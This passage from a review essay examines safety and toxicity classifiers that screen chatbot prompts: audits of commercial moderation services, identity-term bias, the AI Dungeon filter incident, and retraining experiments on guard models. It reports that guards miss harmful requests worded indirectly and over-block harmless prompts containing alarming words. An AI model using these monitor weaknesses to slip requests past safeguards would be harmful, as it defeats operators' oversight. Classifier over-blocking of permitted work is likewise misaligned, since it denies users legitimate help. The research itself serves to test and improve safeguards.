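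False alarms were most common on HateXplain, where every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts. Google's service had a high false alarm rate on every dataset. In one ToxiGen test with 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, it flagged 385 texts, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

Some errors came from the thresholds. Perspective missed three quarters of ToxiGen's hateful texts and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts with only a modest increase in false positives. Lin and colleagues found the same problem when they ran Perspective on chatbot prompts. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

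Because the services have different categories, the auditors selected the categories closest to the labels for each service and dataset, and used the highest score among them. If one of the selected categories scores text by its subject instead of its hostility, the service will appear to raise many false alarms. A customer who used only some of the categories might see different error rates.

### Identity terms and unequal treatment

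Toxicity classifiers can learn from their training data to associate the names of minority groups with abuse. Hartmann and colleagues tested the commercial services for this association by replacing the name of a majority group in a sentence with that of a minority group and comparing the scores. They used 34 pairs of neutral terms in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and another 9,190 sentence pairs based on HateXplain.

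Most minority terms raised the score, though for some groups only slightly. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised it in every service, in both harmless and hateful sentences, while terms for Latinx people usually lowered it slightly. The effects were largest in Amazon's service, particularly for terms for Muslims and Jews in harmless sentences, and smallest in OpenAI's. They were generally smaller in hateful sentences, probably because the scores were already high and had less room to rise.

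HateXplain's own labels contain the same link. Of its sentences that contained one of the neutral minority terms, 85% carried a hate speech label.

The auditors also used SHAP to see which words contributed to the services' errors. For four of the five services, "gay" was among the five words that contributed most to false alarms on at least one of two datasets. To save queries, they analysed only misclassified texts, so the ranking doesn't show whether "gay" had the same influence in correctly classified texts. The word replacements are better evidence because they change only one word in a sentence.

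Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, audited OpenAI's endpoint, Perspective, Google's service and Clarifai's. They used comments that Jigsaw had labelled by the identities mentioned, and 1,147 political comments from Reddit. Their first measure, demographic parity, compares how often a service flags comments about different groups. Their second makes the same comparison, but only among comments that a separate model rated as showing similar regard for the group.

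All four services treated comments about different sexual orientations least equally. OpenAI's service had the largest gaps overall. Google's had the smallest, close to those of a baseline that decided at random.

Demographic parity doesn't depend on whether the comments are toxic. In the Civil Comments data, raters found comments mentioning homosexual people toxic more often than those mentioning heterosexual people, by 5.6 percentage points. A classifier that matched those labels perfectly would have the same gap, while one that flagged every comment would have none. Google's gaps may be small partly because its service flags so many comments. Achara and Chhabra found that it labeled a larger share of comments unsafe than the other services did, whatever the regard rating, and Hartmann and colleagues found it the worst at distinguishing hate from harmless text.

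The audits' different methods help explain why OpenAI's service looks the least fair in one and the least biased in the other. Hartmann and colleagues changed only the name of the group, while Achara and Chhabra compared different comments about different groups. The second comparison therefore includes real differences in how people write about each group, which the measure of regard only partly accounts for. Achara and Chhabra also found that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made some results fairer and others less fair.

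Both audits cover only the versions of these services available at the time. Hartmann and colleagues ran their main tests in spring 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them that summer. Their tests ended before OpenAI released its September 2024 moderation model, and Achara and Chhabra tested an older model, text-moderation-007. Providers often don't disclose a model's version or date, so customers can't assume that published error rates still apply. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, after which its results will describe a service that no longer operates.

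### A word filter on prompts

All three audits used comments, posts or statements about groups of people, and most of the labels concerned hate or toxicity. No audit measured how well a service detects a polite request for dangerous help. The audits are still relevant when an operator reuses one of these services to screen prompts, but their error rates can't be applied to prompts.

An early public example of a prompt filter that reacted badly to particular words comes from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a player types what a character does and a language model continues the story. In 2021 its developer, Latitude, used OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI found that some players were using the game to generate sexual content involving children and asked Latitude to act immediately.

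According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude could either adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games, or quickly build its own. It built its own filter, which it later called simple and admitted it had built poorly. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) calls the filter a blocklist and mentions keyword searches, but Latitude described it at the time only as an automated system, so it may have used more than a list of words.

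Players soon reported false alarms. Wired's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, mentions complaints that the phrase "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. A filter could make this mistake by reacting to the age without checking what was eight years old. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports that the system flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player used an obscenity. In another story, the same player's character was a mother, and the system blocked her from hugging her children goodbye before work. Latitude's chief executive told Vice that these flags were errors. Players also posted examples of content that the system should have flagged but didn't.

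These reports don't establish an error rate, because people are more likely to share a ridiculous false alarm than an uneventful game. They do show that a false alarm can do more harm than blocking a message. Latitude's first version banned players automatically, some wrongly, and some players lost their accounts over text that the language model had written. Employees also read private stories that the system had flagged.

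Latitude ended manual moderation in August 2021 and began sending player inputs flagged by OpenAI's filter to one of its own models instead of blocking them. Players could continue, though with slower responses. This made the filter's false alarms less disruptive but did not make the filter more accurate.

### What laboratories disclose about their own screens

Outsiders can't audit the classifiers around the largest chatbots in the same way, because they can't query them separately. If ChatGPT or Claude declines a request, the user may not know whether a classifier intervened or the language model refused. OpenAI's public moderation endpoint is only a partial exception, since testing it doesn't reveal which other classifiers ChatGPT uses or at what thresholds. Otherwise, outsiders depend on what companies disclose, mainly in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

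Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the company screens for harmful cybersecurity requests to Fable. A probe of Claude's internal activations checks all traffic and sends any conversations related to cybersecurity to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system combines the results from the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block a request. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead.

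Anthropic trained these classifiers on cybersecurity exchanges that broke its rules, not on comments labelled for tone. It added simulated attempts to get around the safeguards, and gave more weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. The rules depend more on the activity than the subject. Fable is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where Anthropic considers the technique more useful to attackers. A classifier that reacted only to the word "vulnerability" couldn't distinguish the two cases.

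To be cautious, Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some benign or borderline uses, though it expects them to do so less often than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more often than the safeguards on Claude Opus 5, which was less capable in most of the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5.

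Anthropic reports that the classifiers scored at the top of its scale for recall on harmful cybersecurity examples. For a separate test on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic drew real conversations from its monitoring probes and had a language model grade them. If the probes miss some kinds of request, the sample will contain few such requests, and the test could overestimate how much the safeguards catch.

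OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions classifiers among the safeguards OpenAI adds in production. To check the model's own behaviour, OpenAI left out these system-level safeguards when it tested the model on difficult conversations from real use and on attempts to get around its refusals. The scores therefore don't measure the classifiers. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so an auditor who sent Astra the same prompt from two accounts could get different answers even if the classifiers judged the wording the same way.

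## What retraining experiments show about the cause

Tests and audits show that many classifiers react to explicit words, but they can't show why. A classifier might have learned to do this from its labels or its pretraining, or the operator might have added a word list. Researchers can test the first explanation by training the same model twice on different data. If only the data change and the two versions rely on explicit words to different degrees, the data are a cause.

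Retraining a classifier can show why it relies on explicit words only if the researchers measure that reliance itself, because a benchmark score can improve for many other reasons. Even if extra training removes the reliance, the original data may not have caused it, since enough new examples might correct the fault whatever its cause. An experiment that produces the reliance in a classifier that didn't have it is better evidence about the cause.

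### One classifier and three datasets

In their RoBERTa experiment, Lin and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the training data. Islam and Surdeanu did the same with prompt datasets. The table shows the F1 of their smaller plain classifier (86 million parameters) after training on each dataset.

| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
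| AEGIS2.0 | 87.4 | 75.0 | 57.1 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.1 | 87.2 | 57.9 |
| ToxicChat | 72.8 | 65.1 | 76.6 |

On every test set, the version trained on data from the same source performed best of the three. The three versions wrongly flagged between 5.6% and 38.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so the choice of training data also affects how a classifier handles alarming words. But the datasets differ in subject, in their definitions of harm and in how much harmful text they contain, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

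Islam and Surdeanu's own design, LEG, is less useful for identifying the cause because it changes more than the data. It adds GPT-4o-mini's labels for individual words and a loss that penalises some mistakes more heavily. The extra penalty applies when a word's label matches the word's usual use in the training data, so it applies to "kill" in a question about killing a person but not in one about killing a computer process.

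### OpenAI's synthetic examples

In 2022, OpenAI tried to correct one case of reliance on words by adding training data. Early versions of its moderation model had classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues therefore wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and labeled the sentence hateful if the subject was a group of people and safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. Neither the harsh adjective nor the word "black" predicts the label in such data, so the model has to detect that the insult is aimed at a group of people.

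They measured the effect with the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw this curve, one lowers the threshold step by step and records precision at each level of recall. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and a common way to estimate it is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

where *M* is the number of hateful texts and $r_k$ is the position of the *k*th hateful text when the texts are sorted by score. Suppose a set contains two hateful texts and the classifier ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 when the threshold reaches the first and 2/4 when it reaches the second, so the average is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1. Random scores give about the share of hateful texts in the set, which for rare content is close to 0.

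OpenAI trained the same model on three datasets, each containing the previous one, and tested it on production traffic. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Training data | Hateful content | Sexual content involving minors | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.592 | 0.063 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.779 | 0.086 |
| The same, plus 60,000 labelled production samples | 0.843 | 0.911 | 0.621 |

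The synthetic examples raised the score for hateful content by 0.134, which Markov and colleagues attribute to the contrast between people and objects. That explanation is less certain because the score for sexual content involving minors rose even more, by 0.187, and sentences about selfish people and blankets can hardly have caused that. The 69,000 examples probably included material that OpenAI had written to correct other weaknesses. The training set also grew by about three quarters.

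OpenAI also repeated the training with a method that encourages a model to use features common to public text and production traffic. This time, the score for hateful content fell from 0.491 with public data alone to 0.476 after OpenAI added the synthetic examples. Some of the original gain from those examples may therefore have come from making the training data more like production traffic, a benefit the new method already provided.

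Production samples had a much larger effect than synthetic ones, raising the score for hateful content by 0.292. The production samples resembled the test data because both came from the same traffic, and OpenAI's annotators had labelled them by OpenAI's definitions. The result supports training on real prompts but doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary. The scores may also be imprecise because only 0.17% of randomly sampled traffic was hateful. If OpenAI drew its validation set of about 5,500 texts at random, the set contained about nine hateful texts.

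Average precision could have risen because the model relied less on particular words or because it recognised more kinds of hate. The experiment is a useful early attempt at the method, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Markov and colleagues say that the curated data reduced the bias "to some degree" but that they could not fully eliminate it. The word "gay" could still raise the hate score.

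### HaloGuard's paired prompts

Astroware AI applied the same idea to requests, on a much larger scale. *HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026) describes training data in which each harmful subcategory has a harmless mirror with the same topic and, where possible, the same vocabulary. For arson, the shared expressions include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the harmless uses include analysing a fire investigation report. A classifier that flagged every prompt containing "accelerant" would wrongly flag the harmless prompt in such a pair.

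A language model writes each pair of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that differ only in intent, using a real prompt as a guide to length and tone. Each harmless request takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history or journalism, and must not give operational detail. Astroware AI counted 155,769 harmless requests of this kind in the pool from which it drew its training data. It kept both requests in a pair together when it divided the data for training and testing, because otherwise the classifier could have recognised a topic from one request while being tested on the other.

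HaloGuard's developer, Astroware AI, reports that the smaller model has an average F1 of 90.9 over seven benchmarks and a false positive rate of 4.3%. It attributes the results largely to the pairs and the other harmless data near the boundary. But it reports no run without the pairs, so it is unclear from these figures how much they contributed. HaloGuard also has a newer base model than its competitors, 1.2 million training examples and a separately tuned threshold for each category. Its training data includes the training portions of ToxicChat, WildGuard's data and both Aegis datasets, whose test portions make up four of the seven benchmarks.

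Astroware AI used XSTest, normally the obvious test for keyword reliance, as one of its training sources for HaloGuard, so a good XSTest score would be weak evidence that HaloGuard doesn't rely on keywords. Astroware AI lists 9,928 records as safe XSTest prompts, but the published benchmark has only 250, so most are presumably variants.

The false positive rate also depends heavily on the test. In Astroware AI's evaluation by language, the smaller HaloGuard wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts, about five times the rate on the main benchmarks, and 68.5% of harmless prompts in South Asian languages. However, the report's discussion of these results gives the English rate as 4.3%, which contradicts the 22.1% figure.

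### Retraining on several wordings of the same request

The most informative retraining experiment is in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne split the 647 harmful requests into 450 for training and 197 for testing, then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on different versions of the training requests. Every retrained guard started from the same weights, was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and had its threshold reset to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. Karne fine-tuned the guard on each version three times and averaged the results.

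The second column of the table shows recall on 105 indirect test requests that Gemma, the protected model, had answered. The next three columns give false positive rates, and the last gives average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

| Added training data | Indirect requests caught | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Same prompts, indirect wording | XSTest harmless prompts flagged | Recall on 24 other sets |
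|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original guard) | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as originally worded | 42% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at three levels of explicitness | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts at three levels | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, with harmless prompts that contain alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

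The classifiers in the second and third rows differ almost only in the wording of their harmful training requests. Both learned from the same 450 harmful requests and 1,350 harmless prompts. For the second row, Karne repeated each original request three times. For the third, each request appeared once at each of the three levels. Recall on indirect requests was 42% with the repeated originals and 98% with the three wordings. The variety of wordings, rather than the subjects of the requests, therefore caused most of the improvement.

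However, the third version had learned a new shortcut, which was to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. All the indirect prompts in its training data were harmful. It flagged 0.7% of harmless prompts in their original wording, but 16.1% of the same prompts after a language model had reworded them indirectly. Some of its 98% recall must therefore have come from this shortcut.

Karne corrected this by replacing the ordinary harmless prompts with 450 harmless ones at all three levels of explicitness. The false positive rate on indirect wording fell to 1.1%, and recall fell only to 89%. This result also answers the objection that the guard might simply have learned to recognise the prose of the language model that rewrote both the training and the test requests. In this fourth version, the harmless prompts had the same machine-written style, so style no longer predicted the label, yet recall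 remained high.

Recall improved less on other benchmarks, rising from an average of 44% for the original guard to 55% for the fourth version across the 24 sets. Twenty-one of those sets are versions of a single benchmark, so the average covers at most four different benchmarks. But the prompts came from other researchers, and Karne removed any that closely matched the training text, so the retraining improved the guard on more than Karne's own requests.

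#### How fine-tuning made alarming words more influential

The XSTest results are the most relevant to the reliance on explicit words. The original guard flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts, or one of 250. After training on harmful requests in their original wording, it flagged an average of 13.7%, or about 34 prompts. Karne's explanation is that the harmful examples contained alarming words and the harmless ones didn't, so the words alone began to count as evidence of harm. The same training raised Llama Guard 3's rate from 1.6% to 37.3%.

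Here, new training data created the problem in guards that had largely been free of it. Both guards kept a false positive rate near 1% on ordinary prompts, so a general increase in flagging can't explain the change. Fine-tuning on any small dataset could also make a guard lose distinctions it had learned. Two further versions help separate these explanations.

In one, Karne added harmless prompts that contained alarming words, again at three levels of explicitness. The XSTest rate was 6.8%, compared with 9.4% without them. In the final version, Karne also penalised the guard for changing its verdicts on harmless training prompts. For these prompts, the loss was

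$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + w\sum_k s_k \log\frac{s_k}{t_k}$$

The first term is the usual loss for the correct label. In the second, $s_k$ is the retrained guard's probability for verdict *k*, $t_k$ is the original guard's, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the two guards' probabilities match. With this penalty, the XSTest rate fell to 4.8%. Both the missing examples and forgetting therefore seem to have contributed, though the uncertainty ranges for the three rates overlap.

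Karne also tried retraining with harmless prompts that all contained alarming words. The XSTest rate fell to 0.3%, but the guard gave very high scores to 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts. To keep false alarms at 1%, Karne had to set the threshold at 0.9995, and recall on the indirect requests dropped to 40%. The high threshold partly explains the low XSTest rate, so a guard can do well on this standard test for keyword reliance and still screen prompts poorly.

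The final version still flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, about twelve times the original guard's rate. False positives increase quickly if an operator sets the threshold for higher recall. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the final version flagged 17.7% of XSTest's harmless prompts, the version before it flagged 32.7%, and the original guard flagged 8.0%. An operator whose users often ask about killing computer processes may prefer the original guard despite its low recall on indirect requests.

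Karne's retraining shows that a few thousand examples can remove most of Qwen3Guard's sensitivity to explicitness and can create other shortcuts. This makes the guard's original training data a plausible cause of that sensitivity, but doesn't prove it, because Karne didn't change those data. Confirming it would require retraining the guard from its base model on an altered version of the Qwen Team's data.

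### Do hard negatives cure the problem or cause another?

*HaloGuard 1.0* presents hard negatives as the main remedy for keyword reliance, but Karne reports that they can weaken a guard. Karne used 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench as hard negatives. When Karne added them to the harmful requests in their original wording, recall on indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%, and the guard became worse than it was before any retraining.

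Karne's explanation is that OR-Bench's harmless prompts approach sensitive subjects indirectly, while only 14 of the original 647 harmful requests in the training set were indirect. Indirect wording therefore appeared almost entirely under the safe label, and the guard learned to treat it as a sign of safety. In the version whose indirect prompts were all harmful, the guard learned the opposite shortcut.

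Adding OR-Bench also doubled the amount of training, because Karne repeated the harmful examples to match the number of harmless ones. The extra training could have caused some of the damage. This can be checked against another of Karne's versions, which had the same harmful requests, the same basic set of harmless prompts and the same total number of examples, but whose additional harmless prompts were the ones with alarming words at three levels of explicitness.

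| Harmless training prompts | Indirect requests caught | XSTest harmless prompts flagged | Recall on 24 other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts at three levels | 89% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 8.3% | 44% |
| The same, plus prompts with alarming words at three levels | 90% | 6.8% | 53% |

The choice of hard negatives explains why recall on the other sets was 9 percentage points lower with OR-Bench, since the amount of training is the same in the last two rows. The hard negatives in the last row also share their vocabulary with harmful prompts, but they reduced false alarms on XSTest with little loss of recall. Karne's results are therefore evidence against one kind of hard negative, and Karne's final recipe relies on another kind.

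Adding OR-Bench's harmless prompts to the training data had almost no effect on recall for Karne's own indirect requests once the harmful training data included indirect wordings. Recall fell on harmful prompts from other benchmarks, which were written in styles that the harmful training data lacked. Including indirect examples among both the harmful and harmless prompts therefore preserved recall only for the kinds of indirect wording in the guard's training data.

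Astroware AI had the same problem with languages. An early version of its data included translations of only the harmful prompts, and the guard then flagged harmless sentences in non-Latin scripts, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The company then translated both halves of each pair. It also applies formats and framings to both harmful and harmless prompts. Both projects include a feature under both labels if it isn't supposed to determine the verdict.

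Karne and Astroware AI disagree about how reliably harmless prompts near the boundary help, and their data differ too much to settle the question. Karne added 1,350 unpaired prompts to a small set and fine-tuned an existing guard. Astroware AI generated more than a million examples, many of them in pairs, and trained its guard, HaloGuard, from a general language model. Karne measured recall separately for indirect wording, while Astroware AI reported overall benchmark scores, so HaloGuard could have the weakness Karne describes without it being visible in the average F1.

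The pairs might even introduce that weakness. A language model writes every mirror from one of nine angles, so the mirrors may share a recognisable style. If harmful examples seldom have that style, the guard could learn it as a sign of safety. Astroware AI tries to prevent this by giving both halves of a pair the same tone and by including harmful requests with respectable pretexts, but hasn't published a test of these precautions.

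An experiment that could decide the question would start from one base model and one set of harmful requests, written at several levels of explicitness. Researchers would train three versions that differed only in the harmless data:

- ordinary prompts
- unpaired hard negatives such as OR-Bench's
- hard negatives paired with the harmful requests in topic, vocabulary and explicitness

All three versions would need the same number of examples and the same false positive rate on ordinary traffic. The researchers would measure false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words, and recall on harmful prompts in styles absent from the training data. If the paired version reduced false alarms without losing recall, Astroware AI's remedy would work and Karne's warning would apply to unpaired data. If recall fell in the paired version too, even careful pairing would teach guards to discount some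 harmful requests.

A first step that needs no retraining is already possible, because Astroware AI has released HaloGuard's weights and Karne has released the requests at all three levels. Running HaloGuard on those requests would show how strongly its verdicts depend on explicitness, but testing whether the pairs caused any such dependence would require training a second HaloGuard without them.

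### Training data generated from a written policy

HaloGuard's pairs are part of a broader method that Anthropic introduced in 2025 with its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic starts from a written "constitution" that describes forbidden and allowed content. A language model generates examples of both, which train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* names this system as its closest predecessor and says that Anthropic never released its weights.

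The method replaces surface labels with labels that record whether a request falls under a rule, which should change how a classifier responds to obscenity. In an example from Astroware AI, HaloGuard scores a crude insult that asks for nothing near zero because there is no harmful request. Perspective API would probably flag such an insult. A single example from a developer is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if the labels determine whether obscenity raises the score.

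A written policy doesn't by itself prevent a classifier from learning shortcuts. Astroware AI's early data followed its policies, none of which defined Chinese text as harmful, but the guard still learned to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of harm. The policy determines the labels, but the developer and the language model that writes the examples determine which words, styles and languages appear under each label.

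Anthropic built its classifiers and their 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, mainly to stop jailbreaks. Karne lists the successor among production systems that use probes on the protected model's own activations. Success against jailbreaks is little evidence of whether a classifier relies on explicit words, because a classifier could resist jailbreaks and still flag harmless questions about chemistry. To isolate the effect of the policy, someone would have to train the same model on the same prompts twice, once with labels for tone and once with labels for what the policy forbids. That experiment would test the original suspicion about toxicity classifiers more directly than any of the retraining results so far.

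### Guard models that read the policy

An operator can also avoid retraining by using a guard that reads a policy with each prompt. If a classifier learns keywords because it has to guess the rules from examples, a model that is given the rules should depend on keywords less. The main evidence, Karne's tests of gpt-oss-safeguard, is mixed. The model's flag rate varied less with explicitness than those of the three conventional guards. But with every threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, it flagged 4.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 0.0% for WildGuard, 0.4% for Qwen3Guard and 1.6% for Llama Guard 3.

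Ten errors in 250 prompts is a small number, however, and the models differ in much more than whether they have a policy. The version Karne tested has 120 billion parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for the others, and it reasons before answering. Either difference could explain why it did better on indirect requests.

Changing the policy while keeping the model fixed is a fairer test. Karne did this once, replacing a policy based on Llama Guard's categories with one based on WildGuard's. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, the guard missed 153 with the first policy and 172 with the second. The guard's verdicts vary so much from run to run that this difference of 19 requests may be mostly noise. Both policies listed categories of harm, and neither was designed to test whether explicitly telling the guard to disregard tone would make it less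 sensitive to tone.
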